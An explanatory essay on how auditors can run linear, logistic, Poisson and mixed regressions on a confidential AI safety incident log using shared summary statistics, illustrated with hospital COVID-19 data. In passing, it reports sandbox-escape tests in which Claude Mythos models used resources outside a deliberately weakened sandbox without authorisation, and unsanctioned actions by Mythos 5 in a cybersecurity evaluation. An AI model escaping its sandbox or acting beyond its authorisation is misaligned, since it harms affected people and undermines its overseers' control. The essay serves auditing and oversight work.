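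Ordinary standard errors can also be unreliable because sessions from one customer, or runs of one test, tend to resemble each other. Cluster-robust standard errors allow for this correlation and need only order-two sums, as long as the developer supplies them separately for each cluster. Cluster c contributes to the middle term through X′y − X′X b, computed from its own records. With few clusters, the basic version tends to be too small. Hanada and colleagues note that simple corrections, such as multiplying the variance by K/(K − 1) for K clusters, can be computed from the summaries, while the more refined CR2 and CR3 corrections require individual records. Sharing sums for very small clusters can breach confidentiality, since the sums for two or three sessions can reveal the sessions themselves.

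### How many numbers?

A dataset with d variables has C(d + k, k) − 1 moments up to order k, where C(d + k, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d + k.

| Variables | Up to order 2 | Up to order 3 | Up to order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35 | 119 | 329 |
| 8 (the invented log) | 44 | 164 | 494 |
| 20 | 230 | 1,770 | 10,625 |

Four of the eight variables in the invented log are yes-or-no columns, which cuts the 494 moments to 320 because 0 and 1 equal their own squares. No session can use both version B and version C, so every moment that includes both is zero, and 294 remain.

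These counts are easy to get wrong. Limpoco and colleagues give a total of 97 for a logistic regression with one outcome and six predictors, matched to order three but excluding third moments that involve the outcome. They count each predictor's own third moment twice, so the correct total is 91.

Each number a developer shares reveals more about the confidential rows, and somebody has to review the release for secrets. These are the reasons to share fewer numbers, since 10,625 are as easy to send as 35. A narrow question can need very few. *Likelihood-Preserving Embeddings for Statistical Inference* (2025) describes a linear regression for which 16 numbers were exactly sufficient. A compressed version with eight numbers kept 99% of the efficiency for the coefficient of interest, a treatment effect, by approximating the parts of the summary that concerned only the control variables. An auditor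 who cares only about the effect of autonomy could try the same approach, but would not be able to ask about anything else.

### Rounding, gaps and definitions

The rounding test by Limpoco and colleagues is less reassuring than it sounds. The differences began in the third decimal place, and a change there could be large compared with the effects estimated in the simpler of their two models (−0.0046 for age and 0.0021 for gender). They report that the direction of the effects and the overall conclusions stayed the same, and they call for a more thorough test.

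Rounding also causes larger errors when two columns are highly correlated, as a column and its square often are. If the five autonomy levels had equal numbers of sessions, autonomy and its square would have a correlation of 0.98. Subtracting 3 from autonomy before squaring it would reduce the correlation to zero. The developer must do this on the real rows, unless it sends full-precision figures from which the auditor can calculate the same result.

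The method assumes that the developer computed every statistic from the same complete records. If some values are missing and the developer instead uses whatever records are available for each pair of columns, the covariances may be so inconsistent that no dataset could have produced them. But leaving out incomplete records can remove much of the data. The hospital dataset has 15,524 records of COVID-19 tests, of which 15,068 went into the linear analysis. The logistic analysis added a column for patient class, such as inpatient or emergency, which was empty in 7,077 records. After Limpoco and colleagues dropped those records and the rarer classes, 6,330 were left.

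Dropping incomplete records from a safety log could do much more harm than shrinking the sample. If reviewers assign severity scores only to sessions that a monitor has flagged, only those sessions have complete records, and the analysis loses all the uneventful ones. Before agreeing to include a column, the auditor should ask how many of its values are missing and why. Missing values can sometimes be imputed. *Multiple imputation for analysis of incomplete data in distributed health data networks* extends the exchange of sums such as X′X and X′y between hospitals to imputation, but imputation also has to happen before the release.

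Each column must also mean the same thing throughout the data. Limpoco and colleagues assume that every hospital defines and measures its variables in the same way. Even within a single AI developer, two teams may understand "autonomy level 3" differently, or reviewers may adopt a new severity scale in June. An analyst with the rows and their dates might notice a jump in June, but a covariance matrix for the whole year averages over it. The release therefore needs a short description of each column, including the dates of any changes and, for yes-or-no columns, which category is coded as zero.

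### Leaving room for questions nobody planned

An auditor can combine the covariance matrices of separate subsets, because sums over rows add up, but can't split a combined matrix back into subsets. The auditor could therefore request separate statistics for each block of the log. The invented log has three model versions, each with and without network access, which makes six blocks. Five other variables remain within each block, so a block needs at most 21 numbers and the whole release needs at most 126. The auditor can then analyse any of 63 combinations of blocks, and can test whether network access or model version changes the effect of any other variable, without having planned those interactions in advance.

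*You Only Compress Once* (Wong, Forsell and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to compress data from online experiments, mostly at Netflix, where the obstacle is the data's size rather than its confidentiality. The method groups rows with identical predictors and stores three numbers per group: the count, the sum of the outcomes and the sum of the squared outcomes. Group averages alone would give the right coefficients but the wrong standard errors, because they omit the variation within each group. With the sum of squares included, both ordinary and robust standard errors exactly match those from the full data. The analyst can also draw histograms of the predictors and later add their squares or interactions to the model.

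Grouping severity by autonomy, network access and model version would require 30 groups and 90 numbers for the invented log. That is twice the size of the basic release, but for those three predictors it would omit very little that the auditor might later need. Tool calls and session length are harder to group because few sessions share exact values. Sorting each into five ranges would raise the total to 750 groups and 2,250 numbers, and some groups would probably contain a single session. Using ranges also changes the coefficients, because the regression no longer uses the original variables.

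These options give the auditor some freedom, but someone still has to choose the blocks, products and ranges before the developer runs the calculation. The auditor should therefore first write an analysis plan that lists the outcomes, the columns and their transformations, the subsets, the type of standard error and the treatment of missing values. The plan should also name one main regression for each question. Otherwise the auditor could try many versions on the artificial log and report the most alarming result, which would give the developer good reason to object.

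Such a plan makes the result more credible, as registering a clinical trial in advance does. It also shows the developer which columns matter before the developer computes the figures, which is a weakness if the auditor can't check them.

The greater loss is in exploration. Nobody working from a planned set of moments could have found Anthropic's fourth cybersecurity incident, which was in transcripts that staff happened upon. This loss is probably acceptable if the auditor is testing a claim the developer has already made, such as that version C causes fewer incidents than version B, because the claim determines most of the plan. An auditor looking for problems nobody has thought of yet would do better to negotiate access to some of the real rows.

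## Can it work for yes-or-no outcomes and rare incidents?

A logistic regression on artificial records can come close to the regression on the real log, but it rarely matches exactly. The model gives each session a score η = x′b, a weighted sum of its predictors, and converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−η). Its log-likelihood is

Σ yᵢxᵢ′b − Σ log(1 + exp(xᵢ′b))

The auditor can compute the first sum from the Gram matrix, because it depends on the data only through X′y, which is part of that matrix. To evaluate the second sum at a new b, the auditor needs each session's own x. The squared errors in a linear regression expand into sums of data times products of coefficients, but log(1 + exp(x′b)) can't be separated this way.

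Two logs can have the same mean, variance, third moment and X′y but different logistic likelihoods. For example, two logs might each have eight sessions and one predictor, x. In the first, x is −1 four times and 1 four times. In the second, it is −2 once, 0 six times and 2 once. Both have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a third moment of 0. But the likelihood also depends on the average of log(1 + exp(xb)), which at b = 2 is 1.127 in the first log and 1.024 in the second.

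### From a Taylor series to moments

A Taylor series gets round this approximately, by replacing the awkward function with a polynomial. Let f(η) = log(1 + e^η), and let a be the score of a session with average predictors. Then

f(η) = f(a) + f′(a)(η − a) + ½f″(a)(η − a)² + ⅙f‴(a)(η − a)³ + …

Since η − a is (x − x̄)′b, each power of it multiplies out into coefficients times differences from the mean. Summed over all sessions, the first-power term is zero, because differences from a mean cancel. The squared term gives the variances and covariances. For two predictors with differences d₁ and d₂, the cubed term is

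(b₁d₁ + b₂d₂)³ = b₁³d₁³ + 3b₁²b₂d₁²d₂ + 3b₁b₂²d₁d₂² + b₂³d₂³

Its averages are the third moment of each predictor and two joint moments of order three. Limpoco and colleagues call such moments polynomial-approximate sufficient statistics.

More moments do not always give a better approximation. The function log(1 + e^η) breaks down where e^η = −1, which happens at the complex numbers iπ and −iπ (and at odd multiples of them). A Taylor series around a converges only as far as the nearest such point, at a distance of √(a² + π²). With a = 0 the limit is 3.14, and the error behaves very differently on either side of it:

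| Highest power kept | Error at η = 2 | Error at η = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.066 | 0.675 |
| 4 | −0.017 | −0.658 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 0.764 |
| 8 | −0.002 | −0.963 |

The limit is about 5.2 at a = −4.17, the intercept in the hospital data that Limpoco and colleagues used. The intercept is close to the true centre, which is the score at average predictors, but not identical to it. With a centre of −3, the limit would be 4.3. If one standard deviation of tool calls added 2 to the score, sessions more than 2.6 standard deviations from the mean would fall outside a limit of 5.2. Adding a fourth or fifth moment could make the polynomial less accurate for those sessions.

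### Building records with a yes-or-no outcome

Limpoco and colleagues therefore build artificial records with the same lower moments as the real ones and fit an ordinary logistic regression to them, rather than maximizing the polynomial itself. In one of their examples, the polynomial differs visibly from the real log-likelihood and leads to a different estimate. Higher moments still affect the regression, but they come from the artificial records and may differ from the real ones.

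Since the Cholesky method can't handle yes-or-no columns or third moments, the procedure is instead:

1. Create the outcome column first, with the same share of ones as the real data. It has to be strictly 0 or 1, because logistic regression software requires that.
2. For the first predictor, adjust all the artificial values together until the sum of squared gaps between artificial and real statistics is as small as possible. The statistics are the mean, the variance, the covariance with the outcome and the third moment (and the fourth, if wanted).
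3. Do the same for each further predictor, now including its joint moments with other predictors.
4. If the data come in groups, such as clinics, repeat all of this for every group.

Steps 2 and 3 use the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, a standard method for fitting curves by nonlinear least squares. Working on one predictor at a time takes much less computing, but the last predictors match less well.

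Yes-or-no predictors may also come out as fractions. An exact match to order four would prevent this. For a column of zeros and ones, the average of x²(1 − x)² is zero, and it depends only on moments up to order four. Any artificial column with the same first four moments must therefore also consist of zeros and ones. Matching only to order three does not guarantee this.

The size of a safety log is a further obstacle. Each step of a textbook Levenberg–Marquardt routine solves a system of equations with one unknown per row, which for 200,000 sessions requires a table of 40 billion entries. An auditor would need an algorithm that uses less memory, or the weighted records in Limpoco's thesis.

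### The simulation and the hospital data

Limpoco and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, with 100 datasets in each of three settings. Every dataset had 3,000 records, split by setting into 30 groups of 100, 50 groups of 60 or 100 groups of 30. The model was a mixed logistic regression whose intercept varied between groups. Its predictors were a bell-shaped variable, a count and a three-level category, with coefficients from −0.24 to 1.20.

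Records matched to order three did about as well as the simulated originals in every setting. Order two gave poorer estimates for the two largest coefficients, 0.74 and 1.20, when groups had 60 or 100 records, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value of 0.74 too rarely. Order four did poorly for the same large coefficients in the smaller groups. A group of 30 has fewer rows than there are moments to match, so the algorithm can't match them all. In further experiments that the paper mentions but doesn't show, orders three and four still worked well for coefficients as large as 2.5, a value that multiplies the odds by about 12.

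The model was hard to fit even without artificial records. The software gave warnings or errors for 39% of the simulated datasets with 30 groups, 17% of those with 50 and 0% of those with 100. For confidence intervals, the figures were 42%, 28% and 7%. Some of the warnings were probably false alarms, and the problem disappeared with groups of 200.

The real test used the 6,330 COVID-19 records mentioned earlier, which came from 57 clinics of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Of these tests, 4.8% were positive. These are the estimates, with standard errors in brackets, from the real records and from artificial ones matched to order three:

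| | Real records | Artificial records |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −4.173 (0.327) | −4.169 (0.322) |
| Male | −0.163 (0.123) | −0.167 (0.123) |
| Emergency patient | 1.214 (0.182) | 1.197 (0.181) |
| Outpatient | 0.536 (0.374) | 0.505 (0.376) |
| Drive-through test | 0.328 (0.245) | 0.250 (0.253) |
| Day of the pandemic (standardized) | −0.253 (0.064) | −0.252 (0.065) |
| Age (standardized) | 0.338 (0.045) | 0.363 (0.052) |
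| Spread of clinic intercepts | 1.076 | 1.078 |

No coefficient changes sign, and none gains or loses statistical significance. The two weakest matches are for drive-through testing and age. Drive-through testing raises the odds of a positive result by 39% in the real data and 28% in the artificial data, and the standard error for age is about 15% too large in the artificial data. Both gaps are well under one standard error, so a reader of the artificial results would reach the same conclusions.

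The residuals are less reassuring. The most negative scaled residual is −1.6 in the real data and −5.3 in the artificial data. The −5.3 comes from an artificial patient who tested negative although the model gave a 97% chance of a positive result. Among real patients who tested negative, the highest predicted chance was about 73%. The artificial records evidently contain some extreme combinations of predictors that no real patient had. This did little harm here, but it could matter more when a handful of high-risk sessions account for most incidents.

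### Approximating the likelihood with a fixed polynomial

*PASS-GLM* (Huggins, Adams and Broderick, 2017) uses Chebyshev polynomials and no artificial records. These polynomials keep the error small across a whole interval, whereas a Taylor series is most accurate near one point. For logistic regression, adding usable terms reduces the worst error within the interval, so the Taylor series' convergence limit doesn't apply. The same breakdown points still affect how fast the error shrinks. By the paper's formula, the error bound roughly halves with each added degree on the interval from −4 to 4, but shrinks by less than a third on the interval from −9 to 9.

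Their experiments used a polynomial of degree two on the interval from −4 to 4, where it is never off by more than 0.069. With the outcome coded as −1 or 1, its square is always 1, so the approximate likelihood depends only on X′X and X′y. The auditor could therefore run the method on the 45 numbers that a linear regression needs. On three of four datasets, more than 98% of the records had scores inside the interval, and the results were competitive with much slower methods. On the fourth, a set of RNA sequences, only about 80% of the records had scores inside the interval, and the method performed poorly.

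A degree-four polynomial is unusable because its leading coefficient has the wrong sign, which makes the approximate likelihood grow without limit as the regression coefficients grow. The next workable degree is six, which would need more than 900 statistics for six predictors.

In *Private Regression via Data-Dependent Sufficient Statistic Perturbation*, Ferrando and Sheldon (2024) used a degree-two polynomial on the wider interval from −6 to 6 and added noise to the statistics for privacy. On census data, their method generally predicted outcomes better than a standard private alternative, as measured by how well it ranked people by risk. But an auditor who wants to know how much autonomy raises the odds of an incident needs accurate coefficients and standard errors.

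Degree two fails for rare incidents. In the invented log, with 50 incidents in 200,000 sessions, real scores lie around −9, far outside the interval from −4 to 4. Maximizing a quadratic gives the coefficients of a linear regression times a constant, which is about 3.06 for that interval. If tool calls follow a bell curve and one standard deviation more of them adds 1 to the score, the quadratic would estimate that coefficient as about 0.0015 instead of 1. It would also put the chance of an incident in an average session at 4.5%, although the overall rate is 0.025%.

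### Adding generated records to the real Gram matrix

In *GLM Inference with AI-Generated Synthetic Data Using Misspecified Linear Regression*, Keret and Shojaie assume that the data holder releases the Gram matrix along with records from an AI generator trained on the real rows. The generated predictors are realistic, but their relationship to the generated outcome is often wrong, so the method discards the generated outcomes.

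It relies on a fact about the real data. Fit both a linear regression, with coefficients θ̂, and a logistic regression, with coefficients β̂. Each fit leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the predictors, and subtracting one condition from the other removes the outcome:

Σ (xᵢ′θ̂) xᵢ = Σ μ(xᵢ′β̂) xᵢ

Here μ(η) is the predicted probability, 1/(1 + e^−η). The auditor can calculate θ̂ exactly from the Gram matrix. Putting the m generated rows x̃ in place of the real ones gives an equation to solve for β:

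(1/m) Σ {x̃ᵢ′θ̂ − μ(x̃ᵢ′β)} x̃ᵢ = 0

Before solving the equation, the auditor adjusts the generated predictors so that their second moments equal the real ones. The part with θ̂ then equals X′y/n exactly, so all the information about incidents comes from the real log, and the generator supplies only the shape of the predictors' distribution. A moment-matched log also has the real log's X′y, so the two methods differ mainly in how they get that shape.

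In simulations with 19 predictors and 500 repetitions, the new method performed nearly as well as having the real data. With 500 records and a true logistic coefficient of 0.9, the average estimate was 0.939 from the real data (standard error 0.485), 0.943 from the new method (standard error 0.488), and 0.556 from an ordinary logistic regression on the generated records (standard error 0.638). The new method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 93.6% of repetitions.

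The proof needs five assumptions:

- The predictors must not have very heavy tails, and none may be redundant.
- Certain variances must settle down as the sample grows.
- The generator's error in the equation must shrink in proportion to 1/√n and approach a bell curve.
- The generated and real data must end up containing the same information about the coefficients.
- The coefficients must lie within fixed bounds.

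The assumption about the generator's error is the hardest to defend, because an auditor can't check it without the real rows. In Keret and Shojaie's simulations, it looked reasonable for logistic regression, although in one setting the errors followed a bell curve at 20,000 records but not at 5,000.

These results provide little evidence about rare incidents, because the coefficients imply that roughly 60% of the simulated records had a positive outcome. A developer would also have to train a generator on its confidential log and review the output. Keret and Shojaie suggest that a random sample of real rows could replace the generated ones. The equation doesn't use those rows' outcomes, so a developer could share a few thousand sessions with the incident flag and severity score removed. This would still be a limited form of record-level access.

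### Exact answers from counts

The difficulty disappears when every predictor is a category, because the second sum in the log-likelihood then needs only the number of sessions in each combination of categories. *PDA in Action* (2026), a guide to studies across several hospitals, cites COLA-GLM, a method that Wu, Reps and colleagues published in 2025. The title of the COLA-GLM paper describes the method as "one-shot and lossless", meaning that each hospital sends its summaries once and the result is the same as if the records had been pooled.

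In a talk to the health-data network OHDSI, Tong (2025) described what hospitals share in COLA-GLMM, the version for mixed models. Each hospital sends a count for every combination of predictor values, the sum of the outcomes (Σy), and the sum of each predictor times the outcome (Σx′y). The same three items are also enough for a logistic regression without group effects, because its log-likelihood depends on the data only through them.

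Hospitals don't have to report how many patients in each combination had the outcome, which is useful when incidents are few. The invented log has 30 combinations of autonomy, network access and model version. The developer would share 30 session counts, the total number of incidents and seven incident sums, or 38 numbers in all. A full table would take 60 numbers, because it needs an incident count for each combination as well as a session count, and many of the incident counts would be 0, 1 or 2, which is revealing. But the auditor couldn't test whether network access matters more for one version than for another unless the developer added the sums for that interaction.

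Hospitals often hide counts between 1 and 10 to protect patients. In Tong's simulation, the pooled and federated log odds ratios were identical when no counts were hidden (both were −0.4014 in one case). With small counts hidden, one pair was −0.310 and −0.303, and another was 0.098 and 0.106. The second pair differs by 8%. *Unlocking efficiency in real-world collaborative studies* (2025), the journal article on COLA-GLMM, gives a maximum difference of only 3.0% for its simulations. Hiding small counts could distort results more for a safety log, because 50 incidents spread over five autonomy levels average only ten per level.

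Continuous predictors must first be grouped into ranges. For example, the COVID-19 mortality study that tested COLA-GLMM on eight databases put all patients under 65 in one age category. Limpoco and colleagues object that such grouping loses information and can introduce bias. An auditor can get exact results with ungrouped predictors if the data holder answers repeated requests. *Federated analytics for non-communicable disease surveillance in the European health data space* describes an early method of this kind, GLORE, in which hospitals exchange new summaries each round until the estimates settle. With a single developer, this amounts to asking the developer to fit the model, and the developer sees every model the auditor tries.

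### Counts of incidents

Some logs record the number of incidents per customer or per week, and the usual model for such counts is Poisson regression. It predicts the average count as e^η, and its log-likelihood is Σyη − Σe^η plus a term that doesn't involve the coefficients. The sum of e^η doesn't separate into data and coefficients either, so continuous predictors again have no exact summary. But the Taylor series of e^η converges everywhere, so enough extra moments will always improve the polynomial, although a wide spread of scores may require a great many.

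In a test with 500 records and a true Poisson coefficient of 0.9, Keret and Shojaie's method estimated 0.906, compared with 0.902 from the real data and 0.227 from the generated records alone. With 20,000 real records, 5,000 generated ones were enough to give almost the same precision as the real data. Their theory requires predictors whose tails are no heavier than a bell curve's. When they used skewed predictors that violated this requirement, the estimates stayed close, but one confidence interval contained the true value 90.8% of the time instead of 95%.

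Poisson regression also assumes that the variance of the counts equals their average, once the predictors are accounted for. Incidents often come in bursts, which makes the variance larger and the usual standard errors too small. *Evidence synthesis for count distributions based on heterogeneous and incomplete aggregated data* (2013) illustrates this with flare-ups of disease in a clinical study. The standard error of the average rate was 0.051 in a Poisson model and 0.068 in a model that allowed for the extra variation. The average rate and the number of patients with no flare-ups were enough to estimate that variation. An AI developer should report how many customers or weeks had no incidents, and the auditor should make the artificial counts match that number.

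### Incidents far rarer than 4.8%

The hospital data contained about 300 positive tests. The invented log has 50 incidents, and its incident rate of 0.025% is about 190 times lower than the hospital's rate of positive tests. Anthropic's search found about one transcript in 69 million. Limpoco and colleagues argue that intercepts below −4.17 are uncommon and that such rare events bias estimates even from real records. They also think large effects damage their method more than a low overall rate does. But much lower rates are normal in safety logs. The log-odds of an incident are about −8.3 in the invented log and −18 in Anthropic's search.

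Part of the problem is that incidents are rare, which would limit the auditor even with every row of the real log. The precision of a logistic regression depends mainly on the number of incidents, and the 199,950 uneventful sessions add little. A common rule of thumb, which *Bayesian Federated Inference for regression models based on non-shared medical center data* repeats, is to have at least ten events per variable. The invented log has only about eight incidents for each of its six predictors besides severity. Suppose versions B and C each ran 60,000 sessions, with 20 and 10 incidents. The odds of an incident are half as high for C, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.23 to 1.07, so the auditor could not rule out that the versions are equally safe.

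Moment matching adds an error of its own, which a simple calculation can illustrate. Suppose that tool calls follow a bell curve in the real log and that their true coefficient is 1 per standard deviation. In the artificial log, tool calls are spread evenly over a range, with the same mean, variance, third moment and covariance with the incident flag. In very large logs, the estimates would be:

| Share of sessions with an incident | Real log | Artificial log |
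|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 4.8% | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 0.025% | 1.00 | 1.30 |

When incidents are rare, log(1 + e^η) is almost equal to e^η, and the sessions with the highest scores dominate the sum over sessions. The estimate then depends on the upper tail of the predictors, which three moments describe poorly. Matching moments up to order four would rule out this particular artificial log, and a real matching algorithm might get closer to the truth. But the moments up to order three allow an error of this size, and the hospital test, at 4.8%, would have shown only about half of it.

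With 50 incidents, the ordinary standard error here is about 0.14, so the matching error of 0.30 is about twice as large. Collecting ten times as much data would cut the standard error to about 0.045 but leave the matching error unchanged. Comparing several artificial logs, as suggested earlier, can help the auditor spot the problem.

Rarity can also interfere with the matching. In this example, the covariance between tool calls and the incident flag is only 0.00025. If the algorithm missed it completely, the sum of squared gaps would grow by only about 0.00000006. A program that stopped once the sum fell below 0.000001 could therefore return a log in which tool calls were uncorrelated with incidents. In the 4.8% case, the same mistake would add about 0.002, far above that threshold. Dividing each gap by the size of its target before squaring fixes the problem.

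A third difficulty arises when an incident can't happen without a certain condition. A model can't break into an outside system without network access, so every such incident has a 1 in the network column. Logistic regression then has no finite estimate for the network coefficient, because a larger value always fits better. Software run on the real log would usually give a warning or an implausibly large number. In the artificial log, the network column may contain fractions, and the regression can then return an ordinary-looking coefficient. The auditor should therefore ask for a count of incidents with and without network access before running any regression.

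For the claim that version C causes fewer incidents than version B, counts are probably the better choice. The developer can share session counts for the 750 groups described earlier, which put tool calls and session length into ranges, plus 16 numbers for the incidents. The auditor then gets exactly the regression that the real log would give with the same ranges. This adjusts for tool calls and length more crudely than the original values would, but 50 incidents could hardly support a finer adjustment.

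## What happens when the log pools different models, tests or deployments?

A regression on a pooled log can give a slope that is wrong for every group in it, and artificial records matched to the pooled moments will reproduce that wrong slope exactly. Suppose a log holds three customer sessions and three cybersecurity tests, where x is the number of tool calls in tens and y is the severity score:

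| Group | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| A (customer sessions) | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| B (cybersecurity tests) | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 6, 5 |

Within both the tests and the customer sessions, severity is one point lower for every ten additional tool calls, so the slope is −1. In the pooled log the slope is +0.71, because the tests have both more tool calls and higher severity than the customer sessions.

Both x and y average 4 over the six sessions. Multiplying each session's two differences from those averages and adding up the products gives 20. Variation within the groups contributes −4 to this total, and the gap between the groups' averages contributes 24. The squared differences for x add up to 28, with 4 from within the groups and 24 from between them. The pooled slope is therefore (−4 + 24) / (4 + 24) = 0.71. An auditor who receives only the totals, 20 and 28, can't split them into within-group and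 between-group parts, and a log without any groups could have the same totals.

One more column fixes this. Let g be 0 for customer sessions and 1 for tests. The covariance matrix is then:

| | x | y | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 5.6 | 4 | 1.2 |
| **y** | 4 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| **g** | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

A regression of y on x and g removes the part of each covariance that g accounts for, which is 1.2 × 1.2 / 0.3 = 4.8. The slope for x becomes (4 − 4.8) / (5.6 − 4.8) = −1, the correct answer for both groups. The coefficient of g is 8, meaning that a test would score eight points higher than a customer session with the same number of tool calls. (No two sessions here allow that comparison directly, so the 8 is an extrapolation.)

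The indicator is not enough if the slopes differ. If the tests had severity scores of 5, 6 and 7, their slope would be +1. A regression with x and g would still fit a single slope to both groups, and that slope would be 0, which is wrong for both. The developer would have to add the product of x and g as a column, or send separate means, covariances and row counts for each group. Sending them separately also lets the auditor check whether the errors are larger in one group, whereas a single regression with a product column assumes that they are equally large.

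### Differences between versions, tests and deployments

Pooling would matter a lot in real safety logs. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before release. The model gets a routine task in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakens the sandbox and leaves something outside it that would help with the task. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), there are 26 such sandboxes, and the instructions may stress urgency but never authorise the model to leave.

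杨 reports that Mythos 5 used something from outside without reasonable authorisation in 25.8% of scenarios. The rate was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. If a log pools these models, the difference of at least sixteenfold between Mythos 5 and the last group can easily make some other factor in the log look effective.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests on Mythos 5 and 1,000 on Mythos 5.2, and introduces a new monitor partway through. The monitor covers 10% of the Mythos 5 runs and 90% of the Mythos 5.2 runs, and has no effect on either model. If Mythos 5.2 misuses outside resources in 1.6% of its runs, the pooled log would still show misuse in 4.0% of monitored runs and 23.4% of unmonitored ones. A linear regression on the pooled log would estimate that the monitor reduces misuse by 19.4 percentage points. Adding a column for model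 version would bring that estimate to zero.

The type of test matters as well. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute cybersecurity evaluation, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic found certain unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1 in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. These rates concern different models, conduct and units (a run can contain many completions), so their ratio is meaningless. If a developer combined both kinds of record in one table without a column for their source, a few dozen test runs could determine the result of any regression on incidents.

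A log's version column does not always identify the system people used. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while Mythos is offered to organisations that apply for access. The auditor would need a deployment column to tell them apart. Even then, a lower incident rate for Fable could come from its safeguards or from its different users, and finer grouping can't separate these explanations unless some users work with both Fable and Mythos.

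### Mixed models for many groups

Indicators work well for three model versions. With hundreds of customers or test suites, they produce hundreds of coefficients, many of them based on a handful of sessions. A mixed model instead treats the groups' intercepts as draws from a bell curve and estimates how widely they spread. For session i in group h,

yₕᵢ = xₕᵢ′b + uₕ + eₕᵢ

where uₕ is the group's deviation from the overall intercept, with variance τ², and eₕᵢ is the session's own error, with variance σ².

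Sessions in one group share the same uₕ, so their outcomes are correlated and the simple likelihood of a linear regression no longer applies. Yet the new likelihood also depends only on order-two summaries. For a group of n sessions, let r stand for the gaps between actual outcomes and the predictions xₕᵢ′b. Apart from a constant, the group adds this to −2 times the log-likelihood:

(n − 1) ln σ² + ln(σ² + nτ²) + (1/σ²) × [Σr² − τ²/(σ² + nτ²) × (Σr)²]

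The outcomes and predictors enter only through Σr² and Σr. The group's Gram matrix gives Σr² by the same expansion as in linear regression, and the group's means and size give Σr.

With the group term, a line with the right slope can fit well even if it runs too high for one group and too low for the other. For example, the line y = 8 − x has a residual r of −4 for every customer session and +4 for every test, so in each group Σr² is 48 and (Σr)² is 144. If σ² is 1 and τ² is 16, the bracket is 48 − (16/49) × 144 = 0.98. Without the group term, it would be 48.

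The slopes can also vary between groups. Let Z hold the columns whose effects vary, such as the constant and autonomy, and let G hold the variances and covariances of those effects. The bracket becomes

r′r − r′Z(σ²G⁻¹ + Z′Z)⁻¹Z′r

In 2022, Luo and colleagues used the Woodbury matrix identity to separate the data from the parameters in this way. The group's Gram matrix contains everything needed, because the columns of Z are also columns of X. Limpoco and colleagues then showed that each group's means, covariances and size are enough, and used them to build one set of artificial records per group with the method described earlier.

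A model in which only the intercept varies between groups needs less than a full set of moments for each group. The Σr² terms add up across groups, so the pooled Gram matrix is enough for them, and the auditor needs only each group's means and size for the rest. If the invented log came from 40 test suites, this would take 396 numbers, compared with 1,800 for a full set of moments per suite. However, the auditor couldn't check whether the effect of autonomy differs between suites.

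Mixed models assume that a group's intercept is unrelated to its predictors. This is false in the six-session example, where the tests have more tool calls and a higher intercept. With σ² at 1 and τ² at 16, the mixed model's slope would be −0.78, which is much better than +0.71 but still not −1. A standard remedy is to add each group's average of x as another predictor, which restores the slope to −1. The auditor already has those averages.

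### The test on 70 clinics

Limpoco and colleagues checked the method on the 15,068 hospital records of COVID-19 tests mentioned earlier. The outcome was the logarithm of the cycle threshold, the number of rounds of amplification a test needs to detect the virus (more rounds mean less virus). The predictors were gender, age, drive-through testing and the interaction of gender with age. They fitted one model in which only the intercept varied between clinics, and another in which the effect of age varied too. Standard errors are in brackets:

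| | Intercept varies | Intercept and age effect vary |
|---|---|---|
| Age, female patients | −0.0046 (0.0015) | −0.0005 (0.0037) |
| Additional age effect, male patients | −0.0061 (0.0020) | −0.0052 (0.0020) |
| Drive-through test | −0.0043 (0.0058) | −0.0038 (0.0059) |
| Spread of clinic intercepts | 0.0216 | 0.0249 |
| Spread of clinic age effects | not estimated | 0.0128 |
| AIC | −20,459.04 | −20,495.15 |

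The table has no separate column for the artificial records because every figure was the same to the last printed digit. The 95% confidence intervals were also the same. In the second model, for example, the interval for age in female patients ran from −0.0081 to 0.0074 on both sets of records. The predicted deviations of individual clinics matched as well.

The algebra guarantees the match, so the comparison of the two models is more interesting. In the first model, age has a clear effect among female patients, but in the second its average effect is almost zero, with a standard error more than twice as large. The second model has the better AIC, by 36 points. It implies that the age effect for female patients lies between about −0.026 and 0.025 in 95% of clinics, so older female patients have more virus in some clinics and less in others. An analyst with a single pooled covariance matrix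 could not have discovered this variation. An auditor might similarly find that autonomy raises severity in some test suites and lowers it in others.

The test covered only 70 of the hospital's 88 clinics. Limpoco and colleagues dropped incomplete records. They also dropped clinics with a single record, because the summary of one patient is that patient's own record. These steps removed 3% of the records but 20% of the clinics. In a safety log, the smallest groups may be the most dangerous tests, which a developer runs only a few times. Merging several small suites into one group would keep their sessions in the analysis but hide the differences between the suites.

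With few groups, ordinary maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the spread between them. Limpoco and colleagues point to two standard remedies, restricted maximum likelihood and the Kenward–Roger correction for tests of coefficients. Each gives the same results on artificial records as on real ones. Even with these remedies, three model versions are too few for a good estimate of how much versions vary in general, so indicator variables are the safer choice there.

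### Standard errors for sessions that come in groups

Siren had more than 1,700 scenarios (Loupia, 2026, *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*) but only 26 sandboxes, or about 65 scenarios per sandbox. Scenarios in one sandbox share the same weakness, so their outcomes are probably correlated. If that correlation were 0.1 and an auditor compared two kinds of sandbox, such as containers and virtual machines, the correct standard error would be about 2.7 times the one calculated as if all scenarios were independent.

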